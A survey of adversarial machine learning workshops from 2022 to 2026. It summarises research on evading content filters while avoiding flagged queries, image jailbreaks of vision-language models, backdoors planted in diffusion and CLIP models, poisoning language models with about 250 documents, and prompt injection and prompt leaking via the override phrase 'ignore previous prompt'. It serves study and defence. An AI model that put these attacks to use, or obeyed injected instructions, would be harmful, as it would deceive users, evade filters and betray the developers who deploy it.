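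By 2024 large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, were the main focus. The call on AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) listed 20 topics. The first eight covered attacks on these models, defences, privacy, ethics and using the models to improve attacks on other systems and defences for them. The other 12 all came from the 2022 list. Seven of the 2022 topics were dropped, including neurobiology and the separate entry for certification and verification, although provably robust methods remained. It is harder to tell whether authors also shifted towards these models, because NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* lists 30 papers by author only, and the list may be incomplete.

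The series probably had no fourth edition in 2025 or 2026. In June 2026 its website still listed the Vancouver meeting as the latest, but this is weak evidence because the same page still gave the 2024 schedule as "to be determined". The organizers could also have returned under another title.

### The Blue Sky track

In 2022 the organisers opened a second track, Blue Sky Ideas, for papers of up to two pages on "visionary ideas, long-term challenges, and new research opportunities". Ordinary papers could be up to six pages long.

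They accepted seven Blue Sky papers that year. Judging by their titles, four fitted the description. These were about threat modelling for AI in practice, agents that must cooperate without preparation when some of them may be hostile, systems with a human in the loop, and how much a learner knows. The other three, which share an author and include *Easy Batch Normalization*, look more like short versions of ordinary technical papers.

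The 2023 programme had four five-minute Blue Sky talks. Three covered a scale for rating how mature an organisation's machine-learning security is, lessons from neuroscience, and cyber defence by people and AI together. The fourth, *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, which Koyejo co-wrote, addressed the AI safety concern that a model might only appear to share its developers' aims. In 2024 the organisers merged the Blue Sky track with position papers and raised the limit to six pages, the same as for other submissions.

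### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a website's filter usually can't see the filter's weights. They can only upload altered versions and see which get through. Researchers had judged attacks of this kind by the total number of queries they needed. The first such attack, Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000, and later ones cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

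Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, a talk at the second edition, argued that this total misses most of the real cost. A website doesn't mind a holiday photograph, but every upload that the filter catches brings the account closer to suspension. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows, and define the cost of an attack as

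cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, including flagged ones, and c₀ is the small price of each query. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the much larger extra price of each.

They tested existing attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier, treating each picture's original class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to find an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 10. The last two columns are for redesigned versions of the attacks. Most of those figures are approximate because they were calculated for this reference from ratios in the paper.

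| Attack | All queries | Flagged | Flagged, redesigned | All queries, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 686 | 1.7 million |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | no redesign | no redesign |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 840 | 520,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 610 | 1.1 million |

The classifier flagged more than half of the queries in every original attack. Counting flagged queries doesn't change the ranking of the four original attacks, but rebuilding them to suit this new measure does. The rebuilt version of OPT, the worst of the four, does better than the original versions of the other three.

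The reason is how the attacks explore the classifier's boundary, the line between pictures it flags and pictures it lets through. OPT tries many random directions and measures how far away the boundary is in each. The newer attacks only check whether a direction is better or worse than the current one, which takes a single query. This saves queries overall, but the classifier flags about half of these checks, and there is no obvious way to avoid this.

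An attacker can, however, measure a distance with very few flagged queries. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Suppose the line between a permitted picture and the banned one has 10,000 steps. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Starting at the permitted end and moving one step at a time may take 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then searching the last 100 one by one, takes at most about 200 queries, with two flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the binary searches in OPT with step-by-step ones, and gave HopSkipJump OPT's way of exploring.

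In the table, the redesigned HopSkipJump saves about 340 flagged queries but adds 1.1 million others, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. They based this partly on Facebook's rules, under which seven violations brought a one-day restriction, while a single album could hold 1,000 photographs. So the redesign may or may not be worthwhile, and they call their L2 attacks "likely impractical". The compromise search doesn't help, because none of the L2 attacks that use it needs fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump.

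They had much more success with RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. Across three classification tasks, the redesigned version reached a limit of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, though it made only two to three times as many queries in total. They also tested both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. At a limit of 32/255, which leaves visible changes, the original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. At seven violations per account, an attacker would use up about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are estimates, because the detector is a paid service designed to receive such pictures, and users aren't penalized for sending them.

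Others have since criticised the work. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) calls it a promising first step but notes that a few hundred flagged queries are still enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the redesigned attacks give ordinary queries no weight and so make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. The figures in the table suggest fewer, up to about 240,000 per hundred, which is still a very large number. This criticism is fair to the attacks but less fair to the measure, which does give ordinary queries some weight.

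A bigger problem is that the step-by-step search sends thousands of nearly identical pictures in a row. Defences that remember earlier queries, the kind Carlini and Tramèr had helped call for at ICLR in 2020, would detect this. Debenedetti and colleagues say their measure excludes such defences.

An attacker can also avoid test queries, which can set off alarms, by building the adversarial example on a different model and hoping it also fools the target, which is called transfer. This is less reliable than an attack tailored to the target. Whether attacks transfer became an important question for the new models that could take images as input.

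### How an image can weaken a language model's refusals

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. One network converts the image into vectors of the same form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes both together. Attackers can therefore use existing image-attack methods against language models. They can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, using the gradient computed from the model's reply back to the image, whereas words are discrete, so improving a text prompt requires a search among possible substitutions.

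Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, also a talk at the second edition, used this to produce jailbreaks. They adapted the usual gradient attack on a classifier, adjusting the picture to make the model more likely to produce a small set of hateful sentences rather than a wrong label. They expected that the picture might help the model repeat those sentences. To their surprise, it also made the model comply with quite different harmful requests, such as those for help with violent crime, which they had not optimised for.

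They tested this on MiniGPT-4, an open model, with 40 harmful requests, and judged ten replies to each by hand. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the harmful content.

| What came with the request | Attacks on groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Picture changed by at most 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
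| Picture with no limit on changes | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text instead | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

In the first row, which is the baseline for the others, MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in two categories, so its resistance there was weak before the picture was added. The other main test included a stricter model, a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. Qi and colleagues gave models 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out offensive language. This version of LLaVA produced offensive text in response to 9.2% of them with no attack, and 52.3% with a picture optimised for that model. Better training had lowered the initial rate but hadn't made the model resistant to the attack.

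The optimised text did worse than the pictures, even though finding it took about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues are cautious about this comparison, since better ways of searching through text might close the gap. (Such methods appeared within weeks.)

Established defences transfer poorly to these models. Adversarial training and certification required too much compute for models of this size, and most versions assume a fixed list of classes, while a language model can write anything. They also assume that the attacker makes only small changes to the input, within an Lp ball. A user attempting a jailbreak has no reason to stay within that limit, because the picture doesn't need to look normal. The limit is relevant only if someone plants the picture where another person's assistant will read it, since that person might notice an obvious change.

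Cleaning the picture first was more promising. Qi and colleagues added random noise and then had an image generator restore a natural-looking picture. With one of the stronger attack pictures, this cut the share of offensive replies on MiniGPT-4 from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary picture. The cleaning worked less well on the attack picture with the smallest changes, for which one setting still left the share at 49.8%. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the cleaning might get round it.

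### Whether the image works on other models

All of this assumes an attacker who has the model's weights, which the makers of the most widely used assistants keep private. Qi and colleagues therefore tried each picture on the other two models in their study. The attacks transferred, but unevenly. A picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of offensive replies from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same underlying language model, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. These figures are for the best of four pictures for each pair of models, so a typical picture would have a smaller effect.

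Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, including Koyejo, tested transfer on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), a paper at the third edition. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built themselves. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful the replies were and how useful they would be to a wrongdoer.

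The researchers first optimised pictures against one model at a time, for 30 different models. Each picture worked only on the model it was made for, and not on others with the same image network, the same language model or similar safety training. Next they optimised a single picture against eight models at once, a method that had helped ordinary adversarial examples transfer to other models since at least 2017. The picture worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. Oddly, optimising a picture against eight models took about as many steps as optimising it against one.

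To find out where transfer begins, they turned to models that were almost copies of each other:

- Some models had the same starting weights, but the developers had trained some of them on extra data. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the models with extra data, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
- A picture made for one model gradually stopped working as that model trained further. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, against 30% with no attack.
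- Two models started from the same weights, but one of them went through an extra first stage that trained only the connection between the image network and the language model. There was no transfer.
- Attacking eight near-copies of a target together worked almost perfectly on the target, except when it was the one with the extra stage.

The third and fourth results suggest that the connection between the two networks matters a lot. The one reliable method needs eight near-copies of a company's private model, which an outsider is unlikely to have, so it isn't much of a threat in practice.

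This contradicts Qi and colleagues less than it seems to. They measured whether replies became more offensive, and making replies more offensive is easier than getting a useful answer to a harmful request. A picture could plausibly do the first on a new model without doing the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pictures may give the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with around 10^100 possible strings in a well-known text jailbreak. With so many options, the search can always find a picture that exploits peculiarities of the models being attacked, even when there are eight of them. If this is right, the pictures failed because of how the researchers searched for them, and a more restricted search might do better. The researchers said they had not shown transfer to be impossible and had lacked the computing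 power to try more sophisticated attacks.

Two later papers support different parts of this. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports text jailbreaks that transfer between models from the same family that Schaeffer and colleagues used, though how well depends on the target. The models are therefore not hard to attack in general. The paper attributes the transfer to the models' training on similar text, which leads them to treat text in similar ways. An image acts more like direct interference with a model's internal state, which differs from one model to the next.

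In February 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reported pictures that do transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to overfitting, in which the search fitted the picture too closely to the model it was optimised on. The new method restricts which pictures the search may consider and gives it a smoother target. Schaeffer and colleagues had guessed that something much like this would be necessary. Their negative result therefore holds for the standard gradient method, but developers shouldn't count on it as protection.

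Images that make a model misdescribe what it sees have been easier to transfer between models than images that bypass its refusals. Researchers were still improving these attacks in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which cites a 2025 paper with "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its title. All three models were private, so the attackers must have developed their images on other models.

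## ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2023: two workshops on backdoors

Two workshops in 2023 dealt only with backdoors, while AdvML-Frontiers covered the whole field. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning* (BANDS) met online on 5 May as part of ICLR. *Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* met in New Orleans on 15 December as part of NeurIPS.

BadNets, the prize-winning attack paper of 2017, warned of dishonest model suppliers. By 2023, many more people were adapting models that strangers had trained. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) gives the example of Waifu Diffusion, which a third party made by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion. An attacker could release a backdoored model in the same way.

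Attackers could also plant a backdoor through the training data, because developers collected millions of pictures and captions from the web and could not check them all. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 attack that needed only 75 poisoned examples out of 3 million and worked at least 80% of the time. A backdoor is also convenient for the attacker because a trigger chosen in advance works on any input, whereas an adversarial example has to be computed for each one, as the organisers of BANDS pointed out.

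### BANDS at ICLR

Purdue University's *BANDS Workshop at ICLR 2023* (2022) names three of the organisers, Xiangyu Zhang and his doctoral students Guanhong Tao and Kaiyuan Zhang. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers from government, universities and industry. They complained that most defences worked only against particular types of backdoor, and that most attacks and defences were for images. They asked whether attackers could plant backdoors in other systems, such as intrusion detectors, what an attack would cost in the real world, and how to build a general defence that also stops unseen attacks.

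BANDS's *Accepted Papers* lists 15 papers, three as talks and 12 as short "spotlights". Judging by titles alone, eight are about attacks, four about defences and one presents a software toolbox. The other two could be about attacks or defences. Four of the 15 concern federated learning. No title mentions intrusion detection, the cost of a real attack or large language models.

The tentative programme of BANDS listed a keynote by Amir Houmansadr, who co-authored the 2021 paper that found simple defences were usually enough in real federated systems. Eight invited talks were to follow, including one by Ben Zhao, whose laboratory built Fawkes. The programme also included a half-hour session on a competition to remove Trojans (another name for backdoors) from trained models.

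### The NeurIPS workshop and its good backdoors

Khoa Doan of VinUniversity in Vietnam and nine others organised the New Orleans workshop. Their call for papers covered much the same attacks and defences as BANDS, and explicitly added language models and image generators. They also asked for "social good applications of backdoors" (NeurIPS, *Backdoors in Deep Learning*, 2023).

The main such application is proving ownership. Before releasing a classifier, a company can train it to give an odd answer to pictures with a secret trigger. If it later suspects a rival of using a copy, it can send triggered pictures to the rival's service and check for the odd answer. If an unrelated model would give that answer one time in ten and its errors are independent, ten odd answers in a row would happen by chance about once in ten billion tries. Yiming Li's invited talk was about how the owner of a data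 set can do the same by putting the trigger into the data. Another use is the trapdoor, a weakness that a defender plants so that an attacker's search for adversarial examples ends there and the defender can recognise the result.

The organisers also mentioned *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which had won an award at ICML that summer, but its method marks the text a model generates and doesn't need a backdoor.

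A backdoor can serve as a watermark, which the model's owner wants to survive if a thief retrains the model. But the victim of a backdoor attack wants retraining to remove the backdoor, so a better removal method may also help thieves erase watermarks.

Three of the six invited talks with published titles were about watermarks or model theft. Florian Tramèr's invited talk was about planting a jailbreak through the human ratings that developers use to train a language model. Judging by the titles, none of the five contributed talks was about a beneficial use of backdoors. Four presented attacks, two of them on language models, and the fifth was Verma and colleagues' paper on removing backdoors. NeurIPS also lists 14 posters, by author only. That list may be incomplete, since the same page omits one of the five contributed talks.

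### A chosen picture hidden in an image generator

Chou and colleagues presented their attack on image generators as a talk at BANDS. A diffusion model makes pictures out of random noise. During training, a program mixes each picture x with noise ε in varying proportions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. At step t the mixture is

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

where āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the last mixture is almost pure noise. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the user starts from fresh noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimate.

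The attackers keep this procedure for clean pictures and use a different mixture for poisoned ones. Let y be the picture they want the model to produce, such as a cat, and r a training picture with the trigger pasted onto it, such as a pair of glasses. The mixture is now

x′ₜ = √āₜ · y + (1 − √āₜ) · r + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

When t is small, the mixture is mostly the cat, and at the last step it is the picture with the glasses under heavy noise. The network learns to output ε + cₜ · r instead of ε, where cₜ is close to half of √(1 − āₜ). For a single pixel with y = 1, r = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and √āₜ = 0.6, the mixture is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the correct output is about 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Because of the extra term, each step of generation removes a little of r along with the noise, until only y remains.

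The user's software stays the same. The model generates an ordinary picture from ordinary starting noise, and the cat when the trigger is added to that noise.

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model, which Google had trained on CIFAR-10, for 50 passes through the data. The table shows their results with a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. Similarity is 1 when the output matches the hat exactly. The quality score, FID, compares ordinary outputs with real photographs, and lower is better.

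| Poisoned share of training pictures | Similarity to the hat, with trigger | Quality score, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 8.53 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 8.81 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 8.89 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 19.09 |

They conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but this overstates their results. Across their ten combinations of trigger and target, the similarity was between 0.27 and 0.65 at 5%, at least 0.92 at 10%, and nearly perfect at 20%. In the two settings where they trained the model from scratch for 400 passes, 5% produced almost exact copies, but ordinary pictures had a worse score of about 18. On larger pictures of faces, 20% was enough for a glasses trigger to produce a cat, while a grey box trigger needed about 30% to produce a hat.

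A user who checked the fine-tuned model's quality would have found it better than the original, though the reason is unclear. A caption in the paper gives a score of 28.59 for a model fine-tuned only on clean pictures and describes this as better than the original's 14.83, although higher scores are worse.

As in BadNets, the attacker is a supplier who controls the whole training run and can use a high poisoning rate as long as ordinary pictures still look good. Getting the trigger into the noise is harder, because the user's own computer normally generates the noise. The attack is more plausible when the model is used to repair damaged pictures, because the user supplies the picture and it may already contain the trigger. In tests of this case, the model produced the target whenever the damaged picture contained the trigger.

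The attack's success also depended on how the user generated pictures. With one trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, the average squared error between output and target was 0.009 with the original step-by-step procedure but about 0.13 with three faster ones, close to the 0.15 of a model with no backdoor. The same three researchers addressed this in VillanDiffusion, one of the talks in New Orleans. According to *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, VillanDiffusion covers various sampling procedures and models that generate images from a text prompt.

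Chou and colleagues found a simple defence by accident. The program estimates the finished picture at every step, and they limited each pixel of that estimate to the permitted range. For the hat at 20% poisoning, this cut the similarity from 1.00 to 0.28 and left the quality of ordinary pictures unchanged. They thought an attacker who knew about the defence could probably get round it.

### Cleaning an image-text model

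Somebody who has downloaded a suspicious model may not want to throw it away. Verma and colleagues studied whether further training can remove a backdoor from models like OpenAI's CLIP, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, or vectors, that can be compared. (The figures below come from the full version of their paper, which Verma and colleagues published in a journal in 2025.)

CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions. Let uⱼ be the vector of picture j and vⱼ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss for the picture is

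−ln [ exp(uⱼ · vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ · vₖ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a learned constant. The loss is low when the picture is closer to its own caption than to the others, and a matching term does the same for each caption. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. If an attacker adds a small patch to some pictures and changes their captions to mention a banana, the loss ties the patch to the word.

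*CleanCLIP* (2023) proposed breaking that tie by fine-tuning the model on clean pairs with the contrastive loss plus a self-supervised loss, which compares each picture and each caption with an altered copy of itself. Because the self-supervised loss handles pictures and captions separately, it can weaken the link between patch and word, while the contrastive loss preserves the rest of what the model has learned.

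CleanCLIP had succeeded on models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, but developers had begun to add the self-supervised loss to pretraining because it made the models more accurate. Verma and colleagues compared the two kinds of pretraining on sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs. They poisoned 0.05% of each set, or 1,500 and 3,000 pairs, with a 16-by-16 patch of random pixels. Every model then labelled more than 99% of patched pictures as bananas.

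They cleaned each model with 100,000 clean pairs, trying many learning rates, and counted a result as clean if it classified at most 5% of patched pictures as bananas. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of each model before cleaning and of its most accurate clean version.

| Pretraining data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Contrastive | 16.00% | 16.49% |
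| 3 million pairs | Contrastive and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

On the larger set, the model with the stronger pretraining lost 45% of its accuracy when the backdoor was removed, while the other model lost none. Verma and colleagues chose models with similar starting accuracy, so the difference isn't due to one being more accurate to begin with. But they used batches of 256 pairs for contrastive pretraining and 128 for the combination, which could have contributed to the difference.

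These were weak models, and the contrast was smaller with a better one. When the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's own CLIP, which left it with an accuracy of about 60%, cleaning reduced that accuracy by 17% after poisoning with the contrastive loss and by 33% with both losses. With a vision transformer as the image network instead, the reductions were 30% and 41%. The pretraining loss made a difference each time, but in these two tests cleaning also substantially reduced the accuracy of the models trained with only the contrastive loss.

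Cleaning may fail because it repeats the losses used in pretraining. To test this, Verma and colleagues added a third loss to the cleaning, based on sorting pictures into 1,000 groups. Cleaning still failed, even when a much stronger model did the sorting, so a new loss is not enough by itself.

The method is harder to use in practice because the owner of a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure whether the backdoor is gone. This hardly matters after contrastive pretraining alone, because the model gets cleaner as fine-tuning goes on. When pretraining used both losses, the best model appeared partway through fine-tuning, and continuing could lower the accuracy and bring the backdoor back. The cleaning data must also be almost perfectly clean. With five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, the contrastive models that kept their accuracy still labelled 30–50% of patched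 pictures as bananas. The models with both losses fared worse. On the larger set, cleaning removed about 80% of their accuracy, and on the smaller set the attack's success rate never fell below 90%.

*Perturb and Recover* (2024) found a simpler way to defeat CleanCLIP. When the triggers were regular patterns such as stripes instead of random pixels, CleanCLIP no longer removed the backdoors well. The paper's 2026 version suggests this is because regular patterns have nothing in common with the alterations CleanCLIP makes to pictures. If so, CleanCLIP works only when the defender happens to choose alterations that suit the attacker's trigger. CleanCLIP's failure on these triggers supports the BANDS organisers' complaint that defences tended to stop only particular backdoors. The paper proposes a cleaning method without strong alterations.

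### The successor at ICML 2025

The New Orleans workshop had a second edition, *Data in Generative Models: The Bad, the Ugly, and the Greats*, at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025 (ICML, *Concluding Remarks*, 2025). Only Doan and Aniruddha Saha returned as organisers, though three of the six new organisers had been speakers or panellists in 2023.

Doan (2025) announced in his call for papers that the workshop would look at the effect of data on AI "beyond backdoor attacks". Poisoning and backdoors were now one of six topics. The others included models that memorise their training data, and test questions that leak into training sets and inflate a model's scores. One ICML talk, *Building Trustworthy LLMs*, was about choosing training data that make language models safer, according to its abstract.

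It is hard to tell how much of the accepted work was still about backdoors. A copy of the programme, *DIG-BUGS*, lists at least five contributed talks by author, without titles. The organisers also gave best paper awards.

### How many documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) published the study mentioned earlier, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, three months after the Vancouver meeting. They planted backdoors in language models with about 250 poisoned documents, in a much larger test of poisoning than any shown at these workshops. Earlier studies of language models had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attack gets harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

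They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and twice as much. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

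They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as with gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to place about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set, so getting 250 documents into a web collection does not look difficult.

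A possible reason for the constant number is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The same pattern appeared in two other tests:

- The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.
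- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

This is strong evidence that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to the danger, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. Companies also train their models after pretraining to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives that. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate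 that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data. Two earlier studies had found backdoors that survived safety training, but one used models trained on less text than is usual for their size, and the other planted its backdoors after pretraining.

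## 2022 to 2026: workshops on attacks against language models and agents

As AdvML-Frontiers expanded from images to language models, other organisers set up workshops on language models alone. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, which had a broader scope, awarded an early prize for research on attacking these models. Its organisers invited papers on robustness, monitoring models for unexpected behaviour, alignment (building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values), and wider risks such as cyberattacks. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI.

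According to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, the workshop accepted more than 100 papers and gave ten of them best paper awards. Two of the company's own researchers won one of these awards, in the adversarial robustness category, for a study of prompt injection.

### Taking over an application's instructions

In 2022 a developer could build a product on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, by writing an instruction, such as a request to correct grammar, and attaching the user's text. The model received both as one piece of text and could not reliably tell the developer's words from the user's. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested two ways a malicious user could exploit this. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the application print a sentence of the attacker's choice instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to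 make it reveal the developer's instruction, which may contain business rules or help in planning a further attack.

"Ignore Previous Prompt: Attack Techniques For Language Models", presented at the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop, tested short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, using a program to combine the two. In 58.6% of attempts, the best attack made text-davinci-002, the newest model tested, print a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of doing its task. Getting the model to reveal its prompt was harder, with a best success rate of 23.6%.

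| GPT-3 model | Goal hijacking succeeded |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 13.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

Each of the 35 applications accounts for 2.9 percentage points, so the gap between babbage and curie means little. The jump between the two davinci models amounts to about ten applications and is unlikely to be chance. The company's summary of the study calls this a "capability-vulnerability paradox" and suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve. A simpler explanation is that models better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because Perez and Ribeiro appear to have picked the attack that worked best on text-davinci-002 and then tried it on the older models.

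The attack got the model to print a harmless sentence 70.0% of the time, a hateful one 58.6% and a violent one 49.3%, so any tendency to avoid vile sentences gave only slight protection. The wording of the attack mattered far more. Three ways of asking for the hidden instruction succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time, so a developer who tried only the first would have concluded that the instruction was nearly safe.

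Goal hijacking is easy to score because a program only has to check whether the attacker's chosen sentence appears in the output. Garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, uses the same test. In the example on garak's *prompt injection* page, GPT-2, a much older model, printed one of the attacker's sentences about one time in five.

Preamble, a private company, reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, six months before Perez and Ribeiro's paper, as it later disclosed in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Perez and Ribeiro's workshop paper added a way to measure the weakness. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes work done in 2022, used the same framework to test other models and to try fine-tuning as a defence.

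In these attacks, the attacker was the application's own user, and the worst result was an embarrassing sentence or a leaked instruction. The risks grew within months. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) pointed out that assistants such as Bing Chat now read search results and documents and could act for their users through other programs, so an outsider could leave instructions in material that somebody else's assistant would read. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and says that companies were adding language models to their products without adequate guardrails. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps Perez and Ribeiro's two aims and distinguishes prompt injections, which make ordinary input look like an instruction from the system, from jailbreaks, which make a harmful request look harmless.

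### ICLR 2023: ChatGPT on altered sentences

ICLR's 2023 workshop on trustworthy large-scale models still covered a mix of subjects. ICLR (2023) lists 16 different papers, two of them as talks. Five appear from their titles to be about language models or the text they write, and others about private training, federated learning or images. Only one title mentions anything adversarial. That paper, one of the two talks, tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

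Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with nine other models in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. Most of their tests came from AdvGLUE, a 2021 collection of sentences with typos, irrelevant additions such as a random web address, and changes made by hand. The largest test came from ANLI, a set of reasoning problems built over several rounds to be hard for language models. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

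| Task | Texts | Random guessing | ChatGPT | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 148 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 40.5 (Flan-T5-L) |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 78 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 28.2 (text-davinci-002) |
| Does one sentence support or contradict another? | 121 | 66.7 | 32.2 | 44.6 (text-davinci-003) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 148 | 50.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 (text-davinci-003) |
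| Does one sentence follow from another? | 81 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 34.6 (text-davinci-003) |
| ANLI | 1,200 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 57.7 (BART-L) |

ChatGPT came first every time, though on film reviews it made 59 errors and the runner-up made 60. Many of the other models did no better than guessing. Two of them, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and BLOOM with 176 billion, have identical scores on seven of the study's eight classification tests. Both may have given the same fixed answer to every text, or one row may be a copying error.

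Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures match the share of all altered texts that a model got wrong, such as 20 of 81 on the fifth task. A model might have got some of those texts wrong without any alteration, and the main results don't include error rates for the original texts. No one had designed the alterations against ChatGPT, which did not exist when AdvGLUE came out. An attacker who adapted the text to ChatGPT's own replies would probably have caused more errors.

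Changing a few words can also change a text's meaning, and therefore the right answer, a problem that small changes to images mostly avoid. One altered film review says only that the viewer is there for raunchy college humour. The official label is "positive" and ChatGPT answered "negative", and it's hard to say which is correct.

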